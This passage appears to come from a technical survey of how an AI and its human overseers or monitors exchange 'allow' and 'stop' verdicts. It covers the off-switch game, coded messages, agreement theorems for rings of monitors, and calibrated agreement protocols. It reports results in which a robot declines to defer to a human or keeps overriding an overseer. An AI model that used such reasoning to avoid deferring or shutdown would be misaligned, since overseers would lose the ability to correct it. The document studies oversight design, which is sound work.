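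The same is true of the three-version file case. With sincere verdicts, the AI and the user earned 8/6 there, against 10/6 with pooled information, because the AI said "allow" for both types of code. Suppose instead that "allow" means type A and "stop" means type B. The user, who already knows the version, then learns the code type and replies with the pooled decision, so they earn 10/6 using the same two words. The AI says "stop" for type B even though, given what it knows, running type B code is worth 1/3 on average.

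A code works only if both parties know it. In the two-test case, an overseer who took the coded "stop" as an order would cancel every action for which the AI saw red. The average payoff would fall by 0.12 to 1.38, and the code raises it by the same amount when she understands it. It is safer to call the message "red" or "alarm" and keep "stop" for real verdicts.

Tong calculated the value of a shared meaning for the warehouse robot, whose request for approval works as an alarm. The robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to the operator wanting to stop a hazardous pull. A request lowers the team's payoff by 100, and stopping a hazardous pull avoids a loss of 840. If both understand that a request means a hazard, asking is worthwhile whenever that probability is above 100/840, or about 0.12. The operator's prior for a hazard doesn't matter, because the operator learns of the hazard from the request.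 Compared with never asking, the team gains 0.3 × (420 − 100) = 96 per proposal on average.

If a request means nothing to the operator at first, it can gain meaning over repeated rounds. She can learn from accidents, since nine in ten hazardous pulls topple a stack or drop an item and safe pulls never do. Alternatively, the robot can start asking whenever it detects a hazard. Tong assumes that the operator takes a request into account only from the next round on, so the first request achieves nothing in its own round but makes later ones useful. Asking in this way is better than always acting if the probability that she would want to stop is above 0.12 divided by the weight the team gives each round relative to the one before. With a weight of 0.9, the threshold is about 0.13. Tong did not work out the best policy over many rounds.

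### What a larger vocabulary can do

Garber and colleagues proved general results about messages in the off-switch game. After seeing their evidence, the human and the AI simultaneously send one message each from a fixed set. Sending a message does not itself reduce their payoff. The AI then acts, waits or switches itself off as before.

Enlarging either party's set of messages never lowers the best payoff the two can achieve, because they can always ignore the new messages and follow their old plan. But their actual payoff may fall if a designer adds messages without working out how the parties should use them.

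We saw that one party can decide alone if the other can report everything it saw, which takes at least as many messages as there are possible observations. This worked in the three-version case because the AI had two types of code to report and two words to report them with, so the user could keep the final say without any loss.

When neither party can report everything, the effect on the AI's willingness to wait is hard to predict. In one example, the human sees a number from 1 to 4 and the AI sees one of five letters. All 20 combinations are equally likely. The table lists the combinations where acting gains something. Acting loses 30 in the rest, and not acting is always worth 0.

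| AI sees | Acting gains when the human sees | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 or 3 | 10 |
| A | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 or 4 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 1 |

Without messages, the best plan collects both 10s and avoids every −30. When the AI sees X, it must wait, and the human must allow on 1 and 3 and refuse on 2 and 4. She then gives the same replies for the other letters. If the AI waited on A, she would allow on 3 and they would lose 30. So it switches itself off on A, B, C and D. They earn an average of 20/20 = 1, and the AI waits in 4 of the 20 cases.

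Suppose the human can send one bit, saying whether her number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). After "low", the AI acts on A, waits on B, and switches off on C and D. After "high", it acts on C, waits on D, and switches off on A and B. After either message, it waits on X. Together they collect every positive payoff in the table, for an average of 26/20 = 1.3, and the AI waits in 8 of the 20 cases. Without the human's bit, it waits in half as many.

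Garber and colleagues measure deference by how often the AI waits, which is a poor guide to safety in this example. Without the bit, the AI either waits or turns itself off, so it never acts without asking. With the bit, it waits more often but also acts without asking in 4 of 20 cases.

Giving the AI one more message can also make it wait less often. In Garber and colleagues' example, the AI has three possible observations, one far more common than the others. With no messages, it does best by always waiting. With two words, it distinguishes the two rare observations and acts without asking on the common one. With three words, it can report every observation and go back to always waiting. The printed payoffs leave a tie, because with two words the AI could also always wait and earn the same 39/4. Raising the smallest positive payoff by half breaks the tie and gives the result they state.

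They explain both effects the same way. New information gives the pair new options for exactly which states to act in, and the best of these may require the AI to wait more or to wait less.

Their paper has a single simultaneous round and leaves sequential play to future work. With many rounds, a party could spell out a long message one word at a time. Three yes-or-no answers distinguish up to eight observations, so in the example with the letters, the AI could report its letter in three coded answers and then always wait, and the two parties would still earn 1.3. The argument for acting without asking would no longer hold, provided there is time and both parties know the code. This result doesn't carry over to sincere verdicts, which may repeat "allow" forever.

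### The off switch as a signalling game

In a signalling game, one party has private information and sends a message, and the other acts on it. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the human is the sender. Her message is a record of choices she has made between pairs of options, possibly with some random error. The robot uses it to estimate how much she values each option, then implements its own proposal, does nothing, or defers to her.

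If the human makes no errors, deferring to her is never worse for the robot, as in the original off-switch game. If she does make errors, a robot that is certain of her preferences never gains by deferring, because her verdict could only turn a correct decision into a wrong one. An uncertain robot may still do best by deferring, depending on how uncertain it is relative to her error rate. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. When it kept a single best estimate of her preferences, it never deferred.

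Benavoli and colleagues also add a penalty for communication that grows with the length of the message, and an extra penalty for deferring. A robot that is certain of the human's preferences then never defers to her, even if she makes no mistakes, because deferring would incur a penalty without telling it anything new. They conclude that a human who values the off switch should not penalize messages to the robot.

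They found that honest messages are best for the human because the robot is trying to maximize her payoff. They note one exception, when random error has reversed her ranking of two options. She may then do best to send a message that makes the robot's estimate wrong too, though they expect this not to benefit her over repeated play and leave the proof for later.

The advantage of honesty is compatible with the advantage of coded verdicts, because the human's message in this game can contain a whole list of preferences, while a verdict must reduce the evidence to one word. Using a code that both parties know is also not deceptive, even if its words would be false when taken literally.

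The same authors extended the model in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). A human who must choose between two options she cannot compare may choose differently on different days. The robot interprets this inconsistency as error, which gives it less reason to defer to her. The remedy is to let her say that she cannot compare them. This supports adding a third verdict, like Krasucki's "undecided", to "allow" and "stop".

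The extension also covers shutdown instructions. If obeying "shut down" has only a finite value to the robot, a valuable enough task will outweigh it. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the instruction lexical priority, so no gain on the task can compensate for evading it. If "stop" is an absolute command, it cannot also be a clue that the listener should weigh against her own evidence, which is another reason not to use it as a code for one red test.

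Another follow-up, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), adapts Garber and colleagues' game and extends it to several steps. It changes the AI's rewards instead of its messages, penalizing any first move that permanently removes future options.

### What richer messages cost the overseer

In the two-test case, better communication gains an average of 0.12 per action. If the overseer has to handle a message about every action, the messages are worth sending only if the burden of handling each one is less than 0.12. If she handles only alarms, which sound for 26% of actions, the burden of each can be up to 0.12/0.26, or about 0.46. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies the broader problem of when to use limited human oversight.

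An exact number is also easy to misuse. Suppose the AI announces 0.31 and the overseer's posterior is also 0.31. If she averages the two, she gets 0.31 and allows the action. The correct answer is 0.64, because each party has separately moved up from the prior of 0.10. She has to multiply the two posterior odds and divide by the prior odds, which gives (4/9 × 4/9)/(1/9) = 16/9. With an alarm, she needs only the rule "stop if the alarm sounds and my test is red".

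The multiplication is wrong if the two parties have read the same sensor. If both saw the same red reading, the probability is still 0.31, and an overseer who combined the numbers would get 0.64 and stop unnecessarily. The model avoids this by assuming that each party knows what the other can see. In practice, if the message includes the reason ("the weight sensor is high"), she can tell that she has already counted it. But a reason helps only if she understands it. Tong's operator doesn't know what a collapsed shelf bracket implies, so the robot's request is more useful to her than its diagnosis would be.

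Extra information can even hurt if the human ignores what the AI's behavior implies. In another example from Garber and colleagues, acting gains 1 in case 1 and loses 4 in case 3. In case 2 it gains 2 if the AI sees A and loses 3 if the AI sees B. If the human can tell all three cases apart and goes only by the average payoff in each, she refuses in case 2, and the two earn 1/3. If she can't tell case 1 from case 2, she allows in both. The AI then asks when it sees A and switches itself off when it sees B, and they earn 1/2. If she understood that the AI asks only when it sees A, the extra detail would do no harm.

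### When a more informative message teaches less

Krasucki compared rules for what to announce. One rule is more informative than another if it distinguishes every pair of sets of states that the other does, and some more. If nobody learns anything in a given state under the more informative rule, nobody does under the less informative one. If a rule gives every set of states a different message, the parties end up pooling all their information in any fair protocol. Between these extremes, a party can end up knowing less under the more informative rule than under the less informative one.

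Krasucki's example has four equally likely states and two events, which we can take to be an outage and a data loss.

| State | Chance of outage | Chance of data loss |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| c | 3/4 | 0.30 |
| d | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The first speaker's cells are {a, b} and {c, d}, the second speaker's are {a, c} and {b, d}, and the true state is a. The table has 0.30 where Krasucki printed 1/3, because 1/3 gives {a, c} and {a, b, d} the same posterior for data loss, which makes the comparison unusable. With 0.30, announcing the posterior for data loss is the more informative rule.

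If they announce the posterior for data loss, the first speaker says 1/2, which rules out c and d. The second speaker now knows the state is a and says 1/2, but would have said the same in b, so the first speaker never learns whether the state is a or b.

If they announce the posterior probability of an outage, the first speaker says 1/2, which is uninformative because the first speaker would also say 1/2 in {c, d}. The second speaker says 5/8 and would have said 3/8 in the other cell, so the first speaker learns that the state is a. The first speaker then says 1/2 again, so the second speaker also learns that the state is a, because in state c the first speaker would have said 3/4.

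Both runs end with the two parties announcing 1/2, so the extra knowledge does not change the number they agree on. A larger example shows that it can affect the decision. This example has seven equally likely states, with harm in 2, 3, 5 and 6, and the usual threshold of 0.4. The AI's cells are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6, 7}, and the overseer's are {1, 3, 7} and {2, 4, 5, 6}.

The AI's posteriors are 1/2, 1/2 and 2/3, so its opening verdict is always "stop" and reveals nothing. The overseer's are 1/3 and 3/4, so her verdict reveals her cell. The AI then has enough information to give the pooled decision as its next verdict. They allow the action in states 1, 4 and 7 and earn 6/7.

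If they announce posteriors instead, the AI first announces 1/2 in states 1 to 4. This rules out states 5 to 7, which had made the overseer's cells look different. Her posterior is now 1/2 in both {1, 3} and {2, 4}, and neither she nor the AI can learn any more. They stop in all four states, allow the action only in state 7, and earn 2/7. The more informative message reduces their payoff by two-thirds.

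This doesn't contradict the theorem of Garber and colleagues, which lets the parties choose what their messages mean. An AI free to send any number could identify its cell, but here the AI must announce its posterior. A small change to the prior removes this failure, as it did the earlier failures of exact posteriors. If state 1 were slightly more likely, the AI would announce 0.49 in its first cell and 0.50 in its second. But if it rounded its posterior to the nearest tenth to make it easier for her to use, it would announce 0.5 in both cells, and the parties would be stuck again.

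## Adding more overseers or monitors

Besides changing the message, a designer can add an overseer or monitor with different evidence. Suppose an AI proposes an action, and a monitoring system, an operator and her supervisor each know something about it. All four use the same verdict rule and know one another's cells. Whether they must reach the same verdict depends on the rule and on who hears which verdicts.

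### When everyone hears every verdict

If every verdict goes to all four parties, the two-party theorem still holds. Koessler (2000), in *Common knowledge and interactive behaviors*, credits Cave with this extension. The proof is the same, except that Liang's ant can step between two states if at least one of the four parties cannot tell them apart.

The parties can still keep a single list of standing states, but they need more replies to know that the exchange is over. With two parties, one reply that strikes off nothing ends it. With four taking turns, the operator's reply may strike off a state even if the monitor's reply just before it struck off none. The exchange ends after three replies in a row strike off nothing, because each party's verdict would then be the same in every standing state.

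### Passing verdicts along in private

Often each verdict goes to only some of the participants. The AI might report to the monitor, the monitor to the operator, and the operator to her supervisor, who sends a verdict back to the AI. Rohit Parikh and his doctoral student Paul Krasucki analyzed such exchanges in a 1990 paper, and Krasucki's dissertation contains the same results with further cases.

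In their model, one party sends its verdict to one other party at each step, following a schedule that everybody knows. The recipient rules out states as before, but the others know only that a message was sent, so the parties no longer share a list of possible states. To interpret a verdict, the recipient has to work out what the sender would have heard by then in each state the recipient still considers possible. As Crescenzi points out, this requires knowing whom the sender has been talking to.

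A protocol is fair if any party is linked to any other by a chain in which each party never stops sending messages to the next. The simplest case is a ring, in which each party always reports to the next and the last reports to the first.

As with two parties, learning eventually stops if everyone has finitely many cells. A designer can find out in advance when it will stop by simulating the exchange from each state.

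### Three detectives who never agree

Union consistency does not guarantee agreement when three parties communicate privately in a ring. Krasucki retells Aumann's example of three detectives who were taught at the same school that adults are more reliable witnesses than teenagers, teenagers more reliable than children, and children more reliable than adults. An adult, a teenager and a child have each pointed to a different suspect.

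| Detective | Has interviewed | Will arrest the suspect named by | Tells the plan to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | adult and teenager | the adult | Brown |
| Brown | child and adult | the child | Cox |
| Cox | teenager and child | the teenager | Adams |

Adams tells Brown whom he will arrest, but Brown has interviewed the adult too, so he already knew. Brown still prefers the child's word. He tells Cox his own choice, and Cox, who has interviewed the child, prefers the teenager's word. Cox tells Adams, who has heard the teenager and prefers the adult's. They can repeat this forever without anyone learning anything.

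Parikh and Krasucki's formal example has the same structure. Suppose each witness names one of two people, with six different suspects in all. That makes eight possible states, numbered 1 to 8. The adult's testimony separates states 1 to 4 from 5 to 8, the child's separates odd from even, and the teenager's separates {1, 2, 5, 6} from {3, 4, 7, 8}. The cells are then:

- Adams: {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, {7, 8}
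- Brown: {1, 3}, {2, 4}, {5, 7}, {6, 8}
- Cox: {1, 5}, {2, 6}, {3, 7}, {4, 8}

Suppose the true state is 1. Adams's verdict narrows the state to {1, 2, 3, 4}, but Brown already knows it is 1 or 3. Brown's verdict narrows it to {1, 3, 5, 7}, but Cox already knows it is 1 or 5. Cox's verdict narrows it to {1, 2, 5, 6}, but Adams already knows it is 1 or 2. The rule is union consistent. It gives {1, 2} and {3, 4} the same verdict as their union {1, 2, 3, 4}, does the same for {1, 3} and {5, 7} and for {1, 5} and {2, 6}, and gives every other set its own verdict.

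The deadlock depends on who receives each message as well as on the rule the detectives follow. If they announced their plans to the whole room, Cox would learn the adult's testimony from Adams and know the state. The same would happen if the messages went around the ring in the opposite direction.

It also depends on the detectives' ranking of witnesses being circular. Krasucki proved that the ranking rule described earlier, in which one fixed order settles every comparison, brings any number of parties to agreement under any fair protocol. The worst-case rule is an easy case to check. Suppose nobody can learn any more and the AI says "allow", which means its cell contains no harmful state. The monitor already knew the AI would say this, so the AI would say "allow" in every state the monitor considers possible. The action is therefore harmless in all those states, and the monitor also says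 "allow". By the same reasoning, so does everyone else around the ring.

### Convexity

Parikh and Krasucki looked for a stronger condition than union consistency. It applies to rules that return numbers, and we can count "allow" as 0 and "stop" as 1. Let A and B be sets with no state in common. A rule f is weakly convex if f(A ∪ B) always lies between f(A) and f(B), inclusive. It is strictly convex if, in addition, f(A ∪ B) lies strictly between f(A) and f(B) whenever the two differ.

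The posterior is strictly convex, because the posterior on a combined set is a weighted average. The detectives' rule is not even weakly convex. If arrests 1 and 2 are for the adult's suspects, 3 and 4 for the child's, and 5 and 6 for the teenager's, then {1, 3} has value 3 and {2, 4} has value 4, but their union has value 1.

Strict convexity guarantees agreement among any number of parties under any fair protocol. To see why, suppose the parties in a ring announce posteriors and nobody can learn any more. Suppose also that the lowest number anyone would announce in any state is 0.2, and that the AI announces it.

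The monitor learns nothing from hearing the AI say 0.2, so the set of states in which the AI says it is made up of whole cells of the monitor's partition. The posterior on that set is 0.2, which is an average of the monitor's posteriors there. None of these is below 0.2, so all of them equal 0.2, and the monitor says 0.2 wherever the AI does. By the same reasoning, the next party says 0.2 wherever the monitor does, and so on back to the AI, so they all say 0.2 in exactly the same states. We can set those states aside and repeat the argument with the next lowest number.

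This proof does not cover one-word verdicts. If A gets "allow" and B gets "stop", strict convexity requires their union to get a verdict strictly between the two, and there is none. So no rule that uses both words, including any threshold rule, is strictly convex. A two-verdict rule is weakly convex exactly when it is union consistent. Both conditions require the union of two sets with the same verdict to get that verdict, and both allow either verdict when the two sets' verdicts differ.

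### Three parties agree, but four may not

Krasucki proved that weak convexity is enough for three parties, so an AI, a monitor and an operator who share any union-consistent rule for "allow" and "stop" will agree under any fair protocol. When the parties communicate in a ring, the proof counts how often the verdict changes from one party to the next. Suppose nobody can learn any more, and let U be the set of states where the three disagree. In each state in U, two parties give one verdict and the third gives the other, so exactly one party says "allow" after hearing "stop" and exactly one says "stop" after hearing "allow".

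A party that says "allow" after hearing "stop" does so throughout its cell, so the whole cell lies in U. U therefore divides into separate cells on which the rule gives "allow", and by union consistency f(U) is "allow". But U also divides into separate cells on which the rule gives "stop", so f(U) is "stop". f(U) cannot be both, so U must be empty.

With a fourth party, the verdicts around the ring can run stop, allow, stop, allow. Two parties then say "allow" after hearing "stop", and their cells may overlap, so union consistency doesn't determine the verdict on the two cells combined. Krasucki's example has five states, a to e. The rule gives "stop" on {a}, {b}, {b, c, d} and {a, d, e}, and "allow" on {c}, {e}, {a, c, d} and {b, d, e}. One can assign verdicts to all the other sets so that the rule is union consistent.

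| Party | Cells | Says "stop" in | Says "allow" in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | {a}, {b, c, d}, {e} | a, b, c, d | e |
| Monitor | {b}, {a, c, d}, {e} | b | a, c, d, e |
| Operator | {b}, {a, d, e}, {c} | a, b, d, e | c |
| Supervisor | {a}, {b, d, e}, {c} | a | b, c, d, e |

Each party reports to the one below, and the supervisor reports to the AI. In state d, the AI's "stop" rules out only e, which the monitor had already ruled out. The monitor's "allow" rules out only b, which the operator had already ruled out. The operator's "stop" rules out only c, which the supervisor had already ruled out, and the supervisor's "allow" rules out only a, which the AI had already ruled out. No one learns anything, so the verdicts keep alternating around the ring. The four parties also disagree in each of the other four states. If they announced the same verdicts publicly, they would rule out e, b, c and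 a in turn, and everyone would know that the state is d.

The detectives' circle has reappeared in a different form. One set of states outweighs another if the two are disjoint, get different verdicts, and their union gets the first set's verdict. Here {a} outweighs {d, e}, {d, e} outweighs {b}, {b} outweighs {c, d}, and {c, d} outweighs {a}. With only two verdicts, the sets in such a circle alternate between "stop" and "allow", so their number is even. Two sets cannot outweigh each other, so the shortest possible circle has four.

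A threshold rule can't produce this example. Under such a rule, each state contributes a fixed amount, its probability times the loss from allowing the action there, with gains counted as negative losses. The verdict on a set of states is "stop" when its total is above zero. {a, d, e} and {b, c, d} both get "stop", so their totals must sum to more than zero. {a, c, d} and {b, d, e} both get "allow", so theirs must sum to zero or less. But both pairs contain the same states, with d counted twice, so the two sums are equal.

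### Threshold rules agree in any number

Krasucki proved that any number of parties who share a threshold rule and a prior always agree under any fair protocol. We can prove this for a ring by comparing payoffs.

Suppose the four parties have exchanged verdicts until nobody can learn any more in any state. The monitor then knows what the AI will say before hearing it and could always copy it, so by the imitation principle its verdicts do at least as well on average as the AI's. If in any state the AI says "allow" and the monitor says "stop", the monitor's verdicts do strictly better on average, because a party says "stop" only when stopping is strictly better.

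For the same reason, the operator's verdicts give at least as high a payoff as the monitor's, the supervisor's at least as high as the operator's, and the AI's at least as high as the supervisor's. Since the payoff never falls around the ring and must return to its starting value, all four payoffs are equal. So no listener ever says "stop" in a state where the speaker says "allow". If any party says "allow", the next one does too, and so on around the ring, so in each state either all four allow or all four stop. The argument also works for any other fair protocol, because every fair protocol contains a route that passes through every party and returns to its start.

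Krasucki's proof adds up the weights of the states, as in the comparison of the two pairs above, and assumes that the threshold is a ratio of whole numbers. The payoff argument works for any threshold.

Krasucki also considered a case in which the verdict is whether to buy. A seller has two dice, one worth $1 and the other worth $100. The $1 die is fair, and the $100 die never shows a six but is otherwise fair. The seller picks one at random and rolls a 2. One gambler learns that the result is below four and values the die at $55. Another learns that it is even and values it at $45. At a price of $50, only the first would buy. When the second hears that the first would buy, she knows that the result is a 2, values the die at $55, and would buy as well. By the theorem, any number of gamblers with other hints about the roll would also come to agree, even if they shared only "buy" or "don't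 buy".

*Consensus, communication and knowledge* (Ménager, 2005) extended the result beyond two verdicts. Parties who each announce the action with the highest average payoff will agree under any fair protocol, whatever actions are available. The payoff argument explains why when there are finitely many actions and the parties break ties by a shared ranking. Once payoffs have stopped rising around the ring, the speaker's action is among the listener's best. The listener picks the highest-ranked of these, so its action ranks at least as high as the speaker's. The rank can't keep rising around the ring either, so the actions are the same. A designer can therefore add a third option, such as running the action in a sandbox, if its payoff is fixed in every state.

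### A ring that ignores its last member

When parties report in a ring, their agreement may hide that one of them has contributed nothing. Suppose the AI, the monitor and the operator each run an independent test in the earlier red and green example, with the stakes that put the threshold at 0.25. The AI reports to the monitor, the monitor to the operator, and the operator to the AI.

The AI says "stop" if its test is red, so the monitor learns the color. The monitor then says "stop" only if both of their tests are red. If the operator hears "stop" and her own test is green, the probability of harm is still 0.31, and she says "stop". If she hears "allow" and her test is red, the probability is only 0.14, and she says "allow". So she repeats the monitor's verdict whatever her own test shows. The AI can learn about the monitor's test from her reply, but nothing about her own test.

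| Procedure | Stops when | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One party alone | its test is red | 0.660 |
| AI and monitor only | both tests are red | 0.756 |
| Private ring of three | the AI's and the monitor's tests are red | 0.756 |
| Public verdicts, AI first | the AI's test and at least one other are red | 0.766 |
| Pooled decision | at least two tests are red | 0.775 |

Adding the operator changes nothing in the private ring. Her test is as good as the others, but the three matching verdicts rest on only two tests. If the verdicts are public, she knows whether the AI and the monitor disagreed at first. When the AI's test was red and the monitor's green, the two results cancel out and her own test decides the verdict. Public verdicts still miss one case, in which only the AI's test is green. After the AI opens with "allow", one red test isn't enough to bring either of the others to the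 threshold for "stop", so neither reveals its red result.

### Letting every listener reply

If a rule is union consistent but isn't a threshold rule, the designer can still guarantee agreement by changing the network. *Protocols forcing consensus* (Krasucki, 1996) showed that some communication networks force agreement under union consistency alone. Ménager and Koessler both report that a network without rings is enough. One example is a star, where the operator exchanges verdicts with the AI, the monitor and the supervisor, but these three don't exchange verdicts with one another.

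If a fair protocol has no rings, a message's effects can return to its sender only along the link it was sent on, so every link must work in both directions. Once nobody can learn any more, the two parties on each link know what the other will say. Their verdicts are then common knowledge between them, so by the two-party theorem they match. Each of the operator's three partners agrees with her, so all four agree.

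Replies would break the deadlock in the four-party example. If the monitor could reply to the AI in state d, the monitor's "allow" would rule out b, leaving the AI with {c, d}. Krasucki's rule gives "allow" for that set, so the AI would change its verdict.

Crescenzi showed that a reporting chain that runs in a circle does no harm as long as two-way links connect everyone, so the designer can keep the circle and require every recipient to reply. If all the links operate at every stage and there are finitely many states, learning takes at most as many stages as the number of parties times the number of states. Crescenzi also notes that nobody needs to reply if one party's evidence already includes everyone else's, because that party can settle the matter by sending its verdict to all the others. A monitor that records every screen the humans look at might be in this position, though it would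 also have to know whatever they had learned elsewhere.

### Agreement without common knowledge

Weyers (1992), in *Three results on communication, information and common knowledge*, proved that people who pass on their posteriors one to one eventually reach common knowledge if they never exclude anyone for good and take every inference into account. The original model therefore did not support Parikh and Krasucki's informal suggestion that parties who talk in private might reach a consensus without its being common knowledge. In Crescenzi's version of the argument, if the parties would agree in every possible state, then each of them always knows what all the others are saying, and this is itself common knowledge.

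The suggestion is right when the parties can be unsure how far the exchange has gone. Aviad Heifetz formalized this in *Comment on Consensus without Common Knowledge* (1996) by making the stage of the conversation part of the state, and gave an example with three parties. In *Common Knowledge and Consensus with Noisy Communication* (2000), Koessler proved that private messages that may not arrive can never create common knowledge, although the parties can still reach a consensus if the protocol is fair and the language is rich enough.

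Suppose the AI sends the operator "stop" over a link that sometimes loses messages. She confirms, the AI confirms her confirmation, and so on. However many messages arrive, the sender of the last one can't tell whether it did, so they can't rule out a state in which it was lost. In that state, the sender of the previous message can't rule out that their message was lost too, and so on back to a state in which nothing arrived. Anything that is common knowledge at the end must also be true in that state.

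A control system that collects the verdicts and cancels the action itself needs only the verdicts. But if the operator and the supervisor must each turn a key, and turning only one does damage, each wants to know that the other will act, which depends on what the other knows about them. Koessler's survey of common knowledge describes work by Michael Chwe on groups whose members join an action only if enough others do. When everyone is linked to everyone, a single round of messages is enough. With fewer links, the best network is usually a star and the worst is a line, although this depends on how many others each member needs.

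Elias Tsakas and Mark Voorneveld's 2007 paper, *Efficient communication, common knowledge, and consensus*, concludes that, contrary to earlier claims, a fair protocol may fail to make the parties' signals common knowledge even when no message is lost. To fix this, they propose that each party send, along with its own message, the latest signal it knows of from everyone else.

That remedy also helps with the earlier examples. Brown would tell Cox about both Adams's plan and his own, and Cox would learn the adult's testimony. In the ring with three tests, the monitor would pass on the AI's "stop" together with its own "allow". The operator would know that their tests had cancelled out, so her verdict would depend on her own test, and the ring would earn 0.766, the same as with public verdicts. Each message would be two words longer.

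## Running the exchange without perfect reasoners

So far, both parties have worked from one list of states with one set of probabilities, and each has computed what the other would announce in every state. No person can do this for a real decision, and nobody can write out the list for an AI with a million sensor readings. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) requires neither a common prior nor flawless inference. In its setting, the same two parties exchange verdicts over many cases and learn the right answer after each one. Each party's predictions need to be right on average, which anyone with a record of past cases can check.

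### Predictions that match the record

Before each verdict, the speaker estimates the probability of harm, which it does not have to announce, and gives the verdict that looks best at that probability. The cases that reach a given round fall into four groups, according to the verdict the speaker gave and the verdict it had just heard. A party is calibrated if, in every group, its average estimate matches the fraction of cases in which the action was harmful.

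Suppose that in 100 cases the AI said "allow" in round 3 just after the overseer had said "stop", and that its probabilities of harm in those cases averaged 0.15. About 15 of the actions should have been harmful. Chance alone could easily make it 12 or 18, but 40 would show that the AI had been overruling her too confidently. The condition tests only the average, so the AI could meet it by giving half the cases a probability of 0.05 and the other half 0.25, even if harm was equally common in both halves.

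An average is enough because the expected payoff is linear in the probability of harm. With the usual stakes, allowing all 100 actions earns 85 × 2 − 15 × 3 = 125, or 1.25 per case, which is what 2 − 5p gives at p = 0.15. Stopping them earns 0, so over the group the AI gained the 1.25 per case it expected from contradicting her.

A perfect reasoner with a correct prior meets the condition, apart from chance deviations, however the other party behaves. A party can also meet the condition without being a perfect reasoner, because the condition involves only the last verdict heard, while a perfect reasoner uses the whole exchange. The two parties don't need the same prior, or any prior, because both are judged against the same outcomes.

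Collina and colleagues assume that both parties learn the outcome of every case, but when an operator stops a pull, nobody sees whether the bracket would have held. Someone has to inspect the bracket afterwards, or the record will have no outcomes for the "stop" groups. The overseer may also never have given a numerical probability of harm. One can still check that, in each group, no more than 40% of the actions she allowed were harmful and more than 40% of those she stopped would have been. If she passes this weaker test, the average payoff of her replies is at least as high as that of the verdicts she was replying to.

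### Approximate agreement

To measure how serious a disagreement is, Collina and colleagues put all payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. In our example, a harmful action scores 0, a harmless one scores 1 and stopping scores 0.6. Allowing is then worth 1 − p, so the two verdicts differ in value by the distance between p and the threshold of 0.4.

Two parties approximately agree, within a margin ε, if each thinks the other's verdict is at most ε worse than its own. Matching verdicts always qualify, but opposite verdicts can too. Suppose ε is 0.1, the AI says "stop" at 0.45, and the overseer says "allow" at 0.32. The AI thinks allowing is 0.05 worse, and the overseer thinks stopping is 0.08 worse. Both differences are within the margin, so the exchange ends even though the verdicts differ.

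A shutdown therefore needs a rule for this case, fixed in advance. "Stop if the verdicts differ" is the obvious choice, and by either party's own estimate it loses at most 0.1 on the scale, or 0.5 in the original payoffs. The control system must also distinguish a near-tie from a real dispute. It can't do this from "allow" and "stop" alone, because each party judges the other's verdict by its own private probability, so each party must be able to add something like "close enough".

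Under Collina and colleagues' rule, the exchange also ends as soon as the verdicts match. In the earlier 16-state example, that would let the harmful action go ahead before the AI could change its verdict to "stop".

### Why disagreement runs out

Suppose 1,000 cases reach round 2. In 100 of them, the overseer answers the AI's "allow" with "stop", and her probability of harm in those cases averages 0.7. If she is calibrated, about 70 of the 100 actions are harmful. Allowing them all would earn 30 × 2 − 70 × 3 = −150, and stopping them earns 0, so her verdicts earn 150 more than the AI's. That is 0.15 per case over the 1,000 cases, or 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale. If the AI is also calibrated and then contradicts her in some of these cases, its verdicts raise the average again.

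Whenever a calibrated speaker thinks the last verdict was more than ε worse than its own, changing the verdict raises the payoff by more than ε on average. A round in which more than a fraction δ of all cases are still in dispute therefore raises the average payoff by more than εδ. The average can't rise by more than 1 in total, so there can be at most 1/(εδ) such rounds, or 100 if ε and δ are both 0.1.

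Collina and colleagues prove that if both parties are calibrated closely enough, then in all but a fraction δ of cases they reach approximate agreement within a number of rounds that depends only on ε and δ, not on the number of states. The theorem also shows that exchanging verdicts still doesn't hurt on average when the parties are imperfect.

Both parties have to be calibrated. If an overseer says "stop" to everything when only 20% of the actions are harmful, a calibrated AI will learn that her "stop" means little and will keep saying "allow". The two will then disagree in every such case for as long as the system runs.

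### How many messages one exchange takes

These results are about long series of cases, but they also cover a single case when two perfect reasoners have a common prior. The reasoners can imagine an endless series of cases drawn from their prior. Every exchange in the series has the same chance of being long, so if at most a fraction δ of them are long, the first is long with probability at most δ. The table gives Collina and colleagues' bounds for one exchange.

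| What the parties exchange | Bound on messages | ε = δ = 0.1 | ε = δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 3/(2εδ) + 1 | 151 | 38 |
| One probability | 3/(ε²δ) | 3,000 | 375 |
| Ten numbers | 30/(ε²δ) | 30,000 | 3,750 |

When the parties exchange numbers, they agree once their predictions differ by less than ε. This is stricter than agreeing on a verdict, since parties at 0.01 and 0.39 both say "allow" even though their predictions are far apart. Progress per round is also slower, because the proof for numbers tracks the squared error. If a party moves its prediction from 0.5 to 0.6, and 0.6 is right on average, the squared error falls by only 0.1² = 0.01. When the parties exchange verdicts, a gap of 0.1 adds the full 0.1 to the payoff.

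The bound for one probability has the same form as the one in Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005). Aaronson proved that the estimates of two perfect reasoners with a common prior come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages proportional to 1/(ε²δ), however many states there are. He also gave a method for parties with limited computing power, but they must sample from the correct posteriors, and the number of samples grows faster than exponentially as ε shrinks.

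The figure of 151 is less exact than it looks. The argument above allows 1/(εδ) rounds, but the theorem for many cases allows only half as many. Its proof adds up the gains for pairs of rounds and then appears to multiply by the number of rounds instead of the number of pairs. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) counts the rounds one at a time and arrives at 1/(εδ). The original proof also treats every unresolved case as one in which the speaker objects to the last verdict, when sometimes only the listener does. For example, if the AI is certain of harm and the overseer answers "allow" at 0.35, she thinks stopping is only 0.05 worse, so her reply adds little. The larger gain comes a round later, if the AI insists. This could double the count, so "one or two hundred" is a safer estimate than 151.

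No operator will exchange a hundred verdicts over one shelf. If either party has only a few cells, the earlier bound, which depends on the number of cells, is much lower. The new bound is for cases in which both parties have too many cells to count.

### Perfect reasoners with different priors

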